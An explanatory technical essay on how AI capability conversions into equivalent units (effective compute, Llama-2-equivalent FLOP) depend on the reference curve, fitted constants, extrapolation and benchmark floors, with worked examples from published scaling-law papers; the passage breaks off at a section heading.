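# How the choice of reference distorts AI capability measurements expressed in equivalent units

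## What equivalent units are and how a conversion works

An equivalent unit expresses an AI model's ability as the amount of some resource that another system would need to match it. The resource may be the computation used in training, the number of parameters in a model, or the working time of a skilled person. Developers use these units to report progress, forecasters use them to extrapolate it, and some safety policies use them to define when a new model needs fresh tests.

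Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) contains a typical example. It reports that the company's new training methods reach the same capabilities as its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta trained a series of small models with the new methods, fitted a curve to their results, and compared how much compute the old and new methods need to reach a given level of performance. The tenfold figure is the ratio between those two amounts. It applies to the test and performance level at which Meta made the comparison, with Maverick as the reference. People tend to restate such a result as "the new model is worth ten times the compute of the old one", which is a broader claim than what Meta measured.

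### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable values are its parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next piece of a text (a token), and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report from a start-up that trains coding models, explains the factor of six. For every token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts, and four more operations when the program works backwards to find the corrections. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, uses 48.9 billion parameters for each token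 and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions on text the developer kept out of training. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 in natural logarithms corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so some papers call the loss "log-perplexity". *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

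Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, do capture that later stage. Researchers also fall back on them when loss would be an unfair test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) wanted to compare models trained on different collections of text, so they couldn't use the loss on any one fixed dataset. They instead used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and accepted noisier results.

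A scaling law ties these quantities together. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from the best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which researchers call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not fully predictable. For a fixed compute budget C, a bigger model leaves fewer training tokens, so the second term falls as the third rises. Training is compute-optimal when the split between parameters and tokens minimizes the sum of the two terms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses constants from the Chinchilla work (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B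 = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28). With these constants, the best use of 10²³ FLOP is roughly 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

Along the compute-optimal splits the formula collapses into a relation between loss and compute alone, and Gundlach and colleagues turn it round to give the compute for any loss:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

This is already a conversion table. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.95 to about 3.4 × 10²³, so a difference of only 0.05 in loss is a factor of about three in compute.

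### The three steps of a conversion

Every equivalent unit comes out of the same procedure. Someone gives the target model, the one to be measured, a test and records its score, s_T. They then give the same test to a reference system at several amounts of a resource x and fit a curve, s_R(x), to the scores. Last, they solve

s_R(x) = s_T

for x. The solution is the equivalent: the amount of the resource at which the reference would have matched the target.

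Magic's report illustrates all three steps. In one of its tests, Magic scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, among other models, on private code that Magic had written or bought. The scores were in bits per byte, a version of loss that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202, where lower is better. The reference was Magic's own current recipe, which the company had run at four sizes from about 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The curve fitted to those runs reaches 0.202 at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, one forty-eighth of the compute DeepSeek used, as estimated by 6ND. On this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore equivalent to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of Magic's recipe, which Magic reports as its recipe being 48 times as efficient.

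Only the meaning of x changes from one kind of unit to another. For a parameter equivalent, x is the size of the models in a reference family, a set of models built by one recipe at several sizes, and the developer's rule for how much data each size gets is part of the reference. For a human-time equivalent, x is hours of work and s_R(x) is the score that skilled people reach after that many hours. (Time horizons, which rest on many tasks of different lengths, are a relative of this.)

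The last step fails if the reference levels off below the target's score, because the equation then has no solution and no amount of the resource is equivalent. Gundlach and colleagues note this for training methods that stop improving, which, informally, would need infinite compute to reach the target's score. Much more often, a solution exists but lies beyond the largest reference system anyone has tested, so the answer depends on extrapolation.

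### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

When the resource is training compute and the reference is a fixed training recipe, the result is the model's effective compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company would probably calculate it. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and improved methods. From the scaling curve of the 2025 methods, it finds that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model's performance.

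That 10²⁶ is the new model's effective compute, ten times that of its predecessor. A factor of three comes from using more physical compute, and the rest, 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or a little over three, comes from better methods. Someone who hears "ten times the compute" needs to know whether it means a tenfold rise in effective compute or a tenfold gain in efficiency, because these are very different achievements. Meta's figure for Muse Spark is an efficiency gain.

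The gain from methods alone is called compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f, such that a new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old method with compute C. In Davidson's example, f(10²⁶) is about 3.3. Here C is the equivalent compute, which the old method would need and the developer of the new model never uses. Most published figures report the function's value at a single point, which Gundlach and colleagues call a multiplier to distinguish it from the function itself. Effective compute is the compute actually used times the multiplier.

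Earlier work had less need for this distinction. Ho and colleagues counted one method as twice as good as another if it got the same result with half the compute. In their model, progress multiplies a system's parameters and data by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. These products are the system's "effective" parameters and data, which together give its effective compute. In this model, a method's gain is the same regardless of the system's size.

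### Why people use these units

Raw scores are hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on one fixed dataset drawn from its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The later rate is seven times the earlier one, but few readers could say whether a drop of 0.156 is large. An amount of compute is easier to judge because it at least has a price.

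Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, says that people really want an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Effective compute looks like an interval scale because its factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and an analyst can total a year's progress as so many orders of magnitude from spending and so many from methods. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median forecast of six orders of magnitude of effective compute from software progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at a company. It converts each order of magnitude into three times as many copies of the AI, running 1.25 times as fast, and about 1.2 standard deviations better on the scale of human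 professionals, though the author attaches "huge error bars" to the last number. Applying this conversion to all six also assumes that each order of magnitude yields roughly the same gains wherever it falls on the scale, which adding logarithms cannot establish.

A second attraction is comparison across years. Ho and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 together and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The research organisation Epoch AI agrees that this progress has been very fast, but its *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

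Early AI safety policies also used equivalent units. In a short post on the Alignment Forum, Thomas Larsen says effective compute is tempting for policy because compute actually spent doesn't reflect improvements in method, and he quotes policies that adopted it. OpenAI's policy called for new evaluations after effective compute more than doubled, but did not define the term. Anthropic's defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in technique, and tracked it with measures such as loss, but did not specify which techniques counted as the baseline or at what scale to compare. Larsen would prefer policies to name benchmark scores directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, likewise proposes that developers compare loss itself, without converting it into compute.

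### When the reference makes no difference

Suppose reference Q needs four times as much compute as reference P to reach any given score. A model equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP of P is then equivalent to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Q, and a better model equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP of P is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Q. The absolute numbers differ, but the second model's equivalent compute is ten times the first's under both references. If Q instead needs four times as much compute as P at the first model's score and eight times as much at the second's, the ratio is still ten under P but becomes twenty under Q.

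So the reference drops out of the ratios only if, with compute on a logarithmic axis, the curves of all references are parallel, each a copy of the others shifted sideways by a fixed distance. Scaling laws make this easy to check. If one plots the logarithm of the reducible loss, L − E, against the logarithm of compute, a power law is a straight line, and straight lines are parallel when their slopes are equal. Write the old method's law as L − E = A/C^a and the new method's as L − E = A′/C^a′. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

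f(C) = k · C^(1 − a/a′)

where k is a constant. The gain is one fixed number if a = a′. Otherwise it changes with compute, and researchers call the improvement scale-dependent.

Gundlach and colleagues measured such slopes on small models. They found 0.093 for a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and 0.089 for a transformer without its post-2017 refinements. By the formula above, the gain between these two grows by only about a tenth for each tenfold rise in compute, and the researchers treat it as constant. The LSTM, the older design that the transformer displaced, had a slope of 0.067, so the gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer nearly doubles with each tenfold rise. The gain also grew in their direct readings from the curves, where the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder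 one.

An equivalent can therefore change with the choice of reference, and it can also change with the choice of test. Magic's advantage over the same DeepSeek model is 48-fold on code but 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The choice of curve matters too, even when nobody disputes the data. Hoffmann and colleagues derived an irreducible loss of 1.69 from the Chinchilla experiments, and a later team that refitted the same experiments got 1.8. A model with a loss of 2.0 is 0.31 above the irreducible loss by the first fit and 0.20 above it by the second.

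## How the fitted curve affects the answer

The two estimates of Chinchilla's irreducible loss differ by only about a tenth of a unit. How much that difference changes a compute equivalent depends on how steep the reference curve is where the analyst reads off the compute. A small error in the loss hardly changes the answer where the curve is steep, but it can change the answer by a large factor where the curve is nearly flat.

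### From an error in the score to an error in compute

Suppose someone measures the target's score with a small error δ. Solving s_R(C) = s_T then leads to a neighbouring point on the reference curve. Over a short distance the curve is nearly straight, so the change in score equals the slope times the change in log compute. Turned round, this gives the error rule:

error in ln C ≈ δ / (change in s_R per unit of ln C)

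An error of 0.1 in ln C, the natural logarithm of compute, is an error of roughly 10% in compute, and an error of 0.69 is a factor of two. A reference curve that is 0.01 too high causes the same error in ln C as a target score that is 0.01 too low.

Suppose loss follows a power law in compute with an irreducible term E, L = E + k/C^a. Plotted against ln C, the curve has a slope of magnitude a(L − E), the exponent times the loss above E. As models improve, L approaches E and the curve flattens, so a given error in loss produces a larger error in equivalent compute.

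Take a reference with the curve

L(C) = 1.9 + (C/10²²)^(−0.05)

and a target that scores 2.6. The target is 0.7 above the floor, so (C/10²²)^(−0.05) = 0.7. To undo an exponent of −0.05 one raises both sides to the power −20, which gives C = 10²² × 0.7^(−20) = 10²² × 1,253, or about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The slope at that point is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.01/0.035 = 0.29 in ln C, or a factor of e^0.29 = 1.33 in C. Solving the equation again confirms this. A target loss of 2.59 is equivalent to 1.67 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more than at 2.60, and a target loss of 2.61 is equivalent to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less. If the loss is really 2.55 rather than 2.60, the equivalent is more than four times as large.

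For a better target of 2.4, the remainder is 0.5 and the equivalent is 10²² × 2²⁰, about 10²⁸ FLOP. The slope is only 0.025 there, so the same error of 0.01 changes the answer by half.

### The irreducible loss is a fitting choice

Nobody observes the irreducible loss directly. The fitting program chooses it along with the other constants, from runs whose losses are all well above it. To isolate its effect, keep the example curve's height at 10²² FLOP (2.9) and its slope there (0.05) as they are, and change only the floor E. The term above the floor must then start at 2.9 − E, and its exponent must be 0.05/(2.9 − E) to leave the slope unchanged. Solving for a target of 2.6 gives

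C = 10²² × [(2.9 − E)/(2.6 − E)]^((2.9 − E)/0.05)

- With a floor of 1.5, this is 10²² × (1.4/1.1)²⁸ = 10²² × 856, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- With the original floor of 1.9, it is 10²² × (1.0/0.7)²⁰, the 1.25 × 10²⁵ from before.
- With a floor of 2.3, it is 10²² × (0.6/0.3)¹² = 10²² × 4,096, or about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The highest answer is nearly five times the lowest. But the three curves differ by at most 0.007 between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, so an analyst whose reference models all lie in that range would need losses accurate to a few thousandths to choose between them. For the better target loss of 2.4, the curves give 2.4 × 10²⁷, 1.0 × 10²⁸ and 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a far larger disagreement. A target of 2.3 or below has no equivalent on the curve with the highest floor.

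One can also drop the floor (the irreducible loss) and fit a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute. In the example, this gives an answer of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an exponent of 0.017 instead of 0.05, although the two curves have the same height and slope at 10²² FLOP. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two in practice.

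Different formulas can also fit real experimental data almost equally well. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. The Chinchilla formula gives an irreducible loss of about 0.22, with a mean relative error of 1.03%. A more flexible formula called Farseer gives an irreducible loss of zero, with an error of 0.82%. Farseer fits slightly better, but a difference of about 0.2 percentage points in average error is weak evidence on whether the irreducible loss for code is above zero.

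Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a floor of 1.9 before fitting their slopes. Ho and colleagues mostly left the floor out because they could not estimate it well from their data, and they checked that this made no practical difference to their doubling times. That check is reassuring for an average rate of progress among models inside the dataset, but much less so for an equivalent hundreds of times beyond the reference runs, where the choice of floor has the most effect.

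### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann fitted different laws

The best-known disagreement between scaling laws began with a fitted curve that let loss approach zero as compute grew. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.057. They found that some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so most of any increase in compute should go into larger models.

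Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow equally, each as C^0.5. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, while Hoffmann's calls for 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann's team tested its rule by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks. Hoffmann's law for loss also differed from Kaplan's, with an irreducible loss and an exponent of about 0.155.

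Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving out embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model, but in Hoffmann's model designs they make up half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about ten million. Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. Leaving out the embedding parameters makes the relation between compute and the best model size bend at small scale, and a straight line fitted to the bend has the wrong slope.

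Pearce and Song checked this by simulation. They assumed Hoffmann's law was true, generated training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left the embeddings out of the parameter counts, and fitted the result as Kaplan had. The exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they also left out the irreducible loss, the exponent for loss was 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent for model size of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

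Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, went through the causes with more than 900 real training runs. They began by copying Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent of 0.86 on one dataset, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before an adjustment brought it down to 0.73. Then they corrected one thing after another:

| Step | Exponent for model size |
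| --- | --- |
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 |

Warmup is the first part of training, when the program gradually raises the learning rate (the size of its corrections). Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size, so some small models were still warming up when they reached their best stopping point. The learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction later in training, turned out to matter little, although Hoffmann's team had suspected it. On a second dataset, the same steps lowered the figure from 0.84 to 0.50.

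Poorly trained small models make a reference curve too steep. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets but made little difference at larger ones. Suppose the analyst in the worked example has reference runs at 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP and knows that the floor is 1.9, but the smaller run's loss is 0.05 too high because nobody tuned it. With the larger run and the target model unchanged, the fitted exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.059. The target, which has a loss of 2.6, is then estimated at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the correct figure.

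### Refitting the Chinchilla data

Hoffmann's own curve turned out to have errors as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to repeat the fit behind the Chinchilla law but did not have the data. They recovered 245 runs from a figure in the paper by reading each dot's position and colour from the file, which fixed the loss to within about 0.01. After dropping five outliers they fitted the same formula and obtained

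L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

This refit, which gave the higher floor, matches the recovered runs better than Hoffmann's law does because of two mistakes in the original. Hoffmann's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The published paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run of 10¹¹ tokens.

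Converting the same loss with each set of constants, along the compute-optimal split, gives the following equivalents in FLOP:

| Loss | Hoffmann, as published | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.10 | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²² |
| 2.00 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 1.90 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

All three columns describe essentially the same experiments. Their answers agree to within a factor of 1.7 at a loss of 2.10, but differ by a factor of about 20 at 1.90, a lower loss than any on the colour scale of Hoffmann's figure.

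Hoffmann's team also reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again with a more exact method and got a central estimate of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. So the corrections did not change the practical advice to scale parameters and data together, but they considerably changed the constants used for conversion.

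Outsiders could find these errors because the figure happened to contain the data. Most scaling-law papers are harder to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 of them. Of these, 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code and 17 released scores or model checkpoints. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or FLOP.

Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of runs under different choices. Fitting programs search from a starting guess. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that started from Hoffmann's constants ended close to them, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. When Li and colleagues left out their own models above about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of data to parameters shifted substantially. Replacing the exact FLOP count with the 6ND approximation had no visible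 effect.

### Beyond the largest reference model

The target in the worked example is equivalent to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest reference run used 10²³ FLOP, the analyst has extrapolated the curve to 125 times that compute, with no measurements beyond the largest run to constrain it. Magic's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro did not require extrapolation, because the answer lay within the range of sizes that Magic had trained.

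*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measures how much equally good curves can disagree. The usual procedure returns the single best fit it finds, whereas Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for every fit that was about as good. Their search divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error any curve in a box could have, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. On an artificial set of runs, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. Extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, these curves disagreed by a factor of 74.6 about the compute needed for a given loss.

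Mlodozeniec and Frei then used four real sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3, to compare curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from weak searching rather than from the data, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. A better search would narrow the range, but the computation needed to show by how much was too large for them to run. Extrapolating 300-fold is also a severe test, though an analyst who measures a frontier model against small academic reference models faces one at least as severe. Only 13 of the 51 papers in Li's survey involved training any model above two billion parameters.

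A formula that fits the existing runs more closely may not extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that adds an interaction between parameters and data. When both were fitted to a large collection of runs, the new formula's error was about half of Chinchilla's inside the data range, but far outside it the two errors were almost equally large. When both were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of those runs, the new formula's error far outside the range was about a sixth of Chinchilla's. Which formula extrapolates better, and by how much, therefore depends on which reference models were trained.

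The best available check is to train a larger reference model and see whether its loss falls on the curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends this, along with looking for patterns in the errors, since a run of errors in the same direction suggests that the formula is wrong. Porian and colleagues ran this check with a model of 901 million parameters, trained on about three times the largest budget in their fit. Its loss fell within the predicted trend. The curve from their tuned runs extrapolated well and the curves from their earlier, flawed set-ups did not, so care with the small models does improve extrapolation at this distance, though a factor of three is far less than a factor of 125.

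### Accuracy curves and their two flat ends

When the test is a benchmark, the reference curve goes flat at both ends. Very small models guess, so they all score about 25% on questions with four options, while very strong models approach full marks. The logistic curve behind time horizons has a similar S shape. By the error rule, conversions near either end are unreliable. If the target answers everything correctly, we can conclude only that it is equivalent to at least as much compute as the reference needs to do the same.

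Researchers have usually predicted accuracy in two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors of the two steps compound, and fit accuracy to compute directly. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and used twelve benchmarks. Their formula for the accuracy Q is

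−ln Q = A/C^α

To correct for guessing, they first rescale multiple-choice scores as (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), so that chance becomes 0 and full marks remain 1. If chance is 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 0.2. They estimate the chance score by averaging the scores of ten very small models. When forecasting, they leave out runs that score less than five percentage points above this estimate, because such low scores vary too much.

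The slope of this curve against ln C is α · Q · ln(1/Q). It is greatest when Q is about 37%, so conversions are most precise there. At 95% the slope is less than a seventh of its maximum.

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are good forecasts of accuracy, but how well they convert into compute depends on the target score. With an illustrative α of 0.2, raising a score by two points multiplies the equivalent compute by 1.3 if the target is 50%, by 3.2 if it is 90% and by 13.5 if it is 95%.

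The curve's maximum is also partly an assumption. The main formula lets a model with unlimited compute reach 100%, but popular benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for such benchmarks. The ceiling then has the same role as the irreducible loss. If the true ceiling is 96%, a target of 95% is one point below it instead of five, and the reference would need far more compute to reach the target than a ceiling of 100% implies.

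The simple formula holds only when the ratio of training data to model size is fixed at 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly compute-optimal by Chinchilla's rule. An equivalent of 10²² FLOP on this curve therefore means 10²² FLOP spent at that ratio. Developers often train on much more data per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter.

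The refitted Chinchilla constants show roughly how much the ratio of tokens to parameters matters. With 10²² FLOP, the predicted loss is 2.141 for a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter and 2.163 for one trained at 160. Because of this small difference, a reference family at 160 tokens per parameter would need about 45% more compute than one at 20 to match any target near this point, so every equivalent would be about 45% larger. A ratio that varies between reference models can also tilt the curve. If a family's small models have 160 tokens per parameter and its large ones have 20, it will appear to improve faster with compute than it really does. Krajewski and colleagues handle mixed ratios with a longer formula that has separate terms for parameters and data, and its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 percentage points. To get a single amount of compute from this formula, the analyst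 has to pick a ratio first.

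## Converting benchmark scores into the compute of a chosen model family

An analyst can fix the ratio of tokens to parameters only by training the reference models, and few people outside the large AI companies can afford a long series of training runs. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead builds scaling laws from models that other people had already trained and published. The method converts a model's benchmark scores into family-equivalent compute, which is the compute that a named family of models would need to match those scores. In most of the paper's plots the family is Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the horizontal axis is in "Llama-2 FLOP".

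### From scores to Llama-2 FLOP

Ruan and colleagues began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Base models have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. The benchmarks included GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores are partly redundant. Principal component analysis can therefore summarize them with fewer numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most, then a second weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance between models, and the first three together for about 97%. All eight benchmarks have a positive weight in the first component, from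 0.08 for a test of truthfulness to 0.55 for GSM8K, and Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability.

They then estimated each model's training compute as 6ND, where the developer had published the parameters and tokens, and plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute, one family at a time. They show twelve families, and in all of them the points lie close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, is between 0.94 and 1.00. For Llama-2 the line is

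PC1 = 0.52 · log₁₀(C/10²¹) − 0.92

so ten times the compute adds 0.52 to the first component.

The last ingredient is a task whose results one wants to predict. A regression combines the three components into one capability score S for that task, and an S-shaped curve turns S into accuracy:

S = β₁PC1 + β₂PC2 + β₃PC3 + α

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−S))

If every component is linear in log compute within a family f, then S is too:

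S = a_f · log₁₀C + b_f

Solving for C gives the family-equivalent compute of any model with score S:

log₁₀C_f = (S − b_f)/a_f

For GSM8K with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the Llama-2 line is S = 2.04x − 5.53, with x = log₁₀(C/10²¹). Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of the components here because including it would have made the prediction trivial. A model with S = 1 has a predicted accuracy of 73%. On the Llama-2 line, S = 1 corresponds to x = 6.53/2.04 = 3.2, so the model is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁴ Llama-2 FLOP, nearly twice the compute Meta used to train the largest Llama-2.

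This calculation does not use the target model's own compute, so Ruan and colleagues could place GPT-4 and Claude 2 on such a scale even though OpenAI and Anthropic had not published how much compute they used. The weights β depend on the task, however, so the same model can have different Llama-2 equivalents for different tasks.

### What a change of family does

Suppose two families follow S = a_f · log₁₀C + b_f and S = a_g · log₁₀C + b_g. A target has the same S whichever family serves as the reference, so one can set the two expressions equal and solve:

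log₁₀C_g = (a_f/a_g) · log₁₀C_f + (b_f − b_g)/a_g

In log units, then, the equivalents in the two families are related by a straight line. Subtracting this equation for one model from the same equation for another removes the intercepts:

ratio in g units = (ratio in f units)^(a_f/a_g)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent is 1 and both families give the same ratio. This is the parallel-curves condition from the scaling laws. If the slopes differ, the families give different ratios, and the discrepancy grows as the two models' scores get further apart.

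Take a family A with S = log₁₀C − 22 and a family B with S = 0.8(log₁₀C − 22) + 0.4.

| Score of the target | Equivalent in A | Equivalent in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10²³ | 5.6 × 10²² |
| 2 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Ratio | 10 | 18 |

The 0.4 in B's formula divides every B equivalent by 3.2, so it cancels out of the ratio. The difference between 10 and 18 comes entirely from the slope of 0.8, since 10^(1/0.8) = 17.8.

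Now suppose a safety rule requires new tests whenever equivalent compute has risen fourfold since the last tested model, a threshold that some real policies have used. A new model scores 0.55 higher than the last tested one. This is a 3.5-fold rise in A units (10^0.55), which doesn't trigger new tests, but a 4.9-fold rise in B units (10^(0.55/0.8)), which does. For any score gap between 0.48 and 0.60, whether the developer has to run the tests depends on which family is the reference. This happens even though both families in the example fit their own data perfectly and there is no measurement error.

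### How much real slopes differ

The slopes of A and B differ by a fifth, a small difference compared with those Ruan and colleagues found. The slopes they found for the first component range from 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta, to 0.58 for CodeLlama, which is Llama-2 trained further on code. An improvement of 0.52 in the first component corresponds to ten times the compute in Llama-2 units, but 10^(0.52/0.13), or ten thousand times, in OPT units.

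Much of that gap probably comes from the benchmarks' floors rather than Meta's recipes. All eight OPT models score between 24% and 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and none gets more than about 1% on HumanEval. Extra compute hardly changes such scores, so the OPT line is shallow. The formula does give a figure of ten thousand, but that extrapolation is hard to take seriously because a much larger OPT model would presumably score above the floor, and the line would then steepen.

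The chain-of-thought curve allows a fairer comparison, because Ruan and colleagues drew it in the units of five families. Their fitted curves imply these equivalents:

| Reference family | Models in family | FLOP equivalent to 50% accuracy | Rise in compute from 50% to 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 2 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 times |
| CodeLlama | 4 | 8.5 × 10²³ | 2.9 times |
| Llama-2 | 3 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 times |
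| DeepSeek-Coder | 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 11 times |
| Phi | 2 | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 13 times |

The compute equivalent of a model with 50% accuracy varies by a factor of about 640 across the five reference families. An improvement from 50% to 75% would stay under a fourfold trigger in three families and far exceed it in the other two. Phi is an outlier because, as Ruan and colleagues point out, its developer trained it partly on text generated by other models, and the count excludes the compute used to generate that text.

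The second and third components add to the problem when a task depends on them. Ruan and colleagues associate the second with reasoning. It falls with compute in Llama-2, rises in OPT and stays flat in Falcon, so its contribution to the slope of S can differ in sign between families. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with six benchmarks on a much larger collection of models from 2022 to 2026. Three components again covered about 95% of the variance. Only the first clearly rose with compute, which makes compute a natural scale for it but a poor one for the other two.

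### Three models and a straight line

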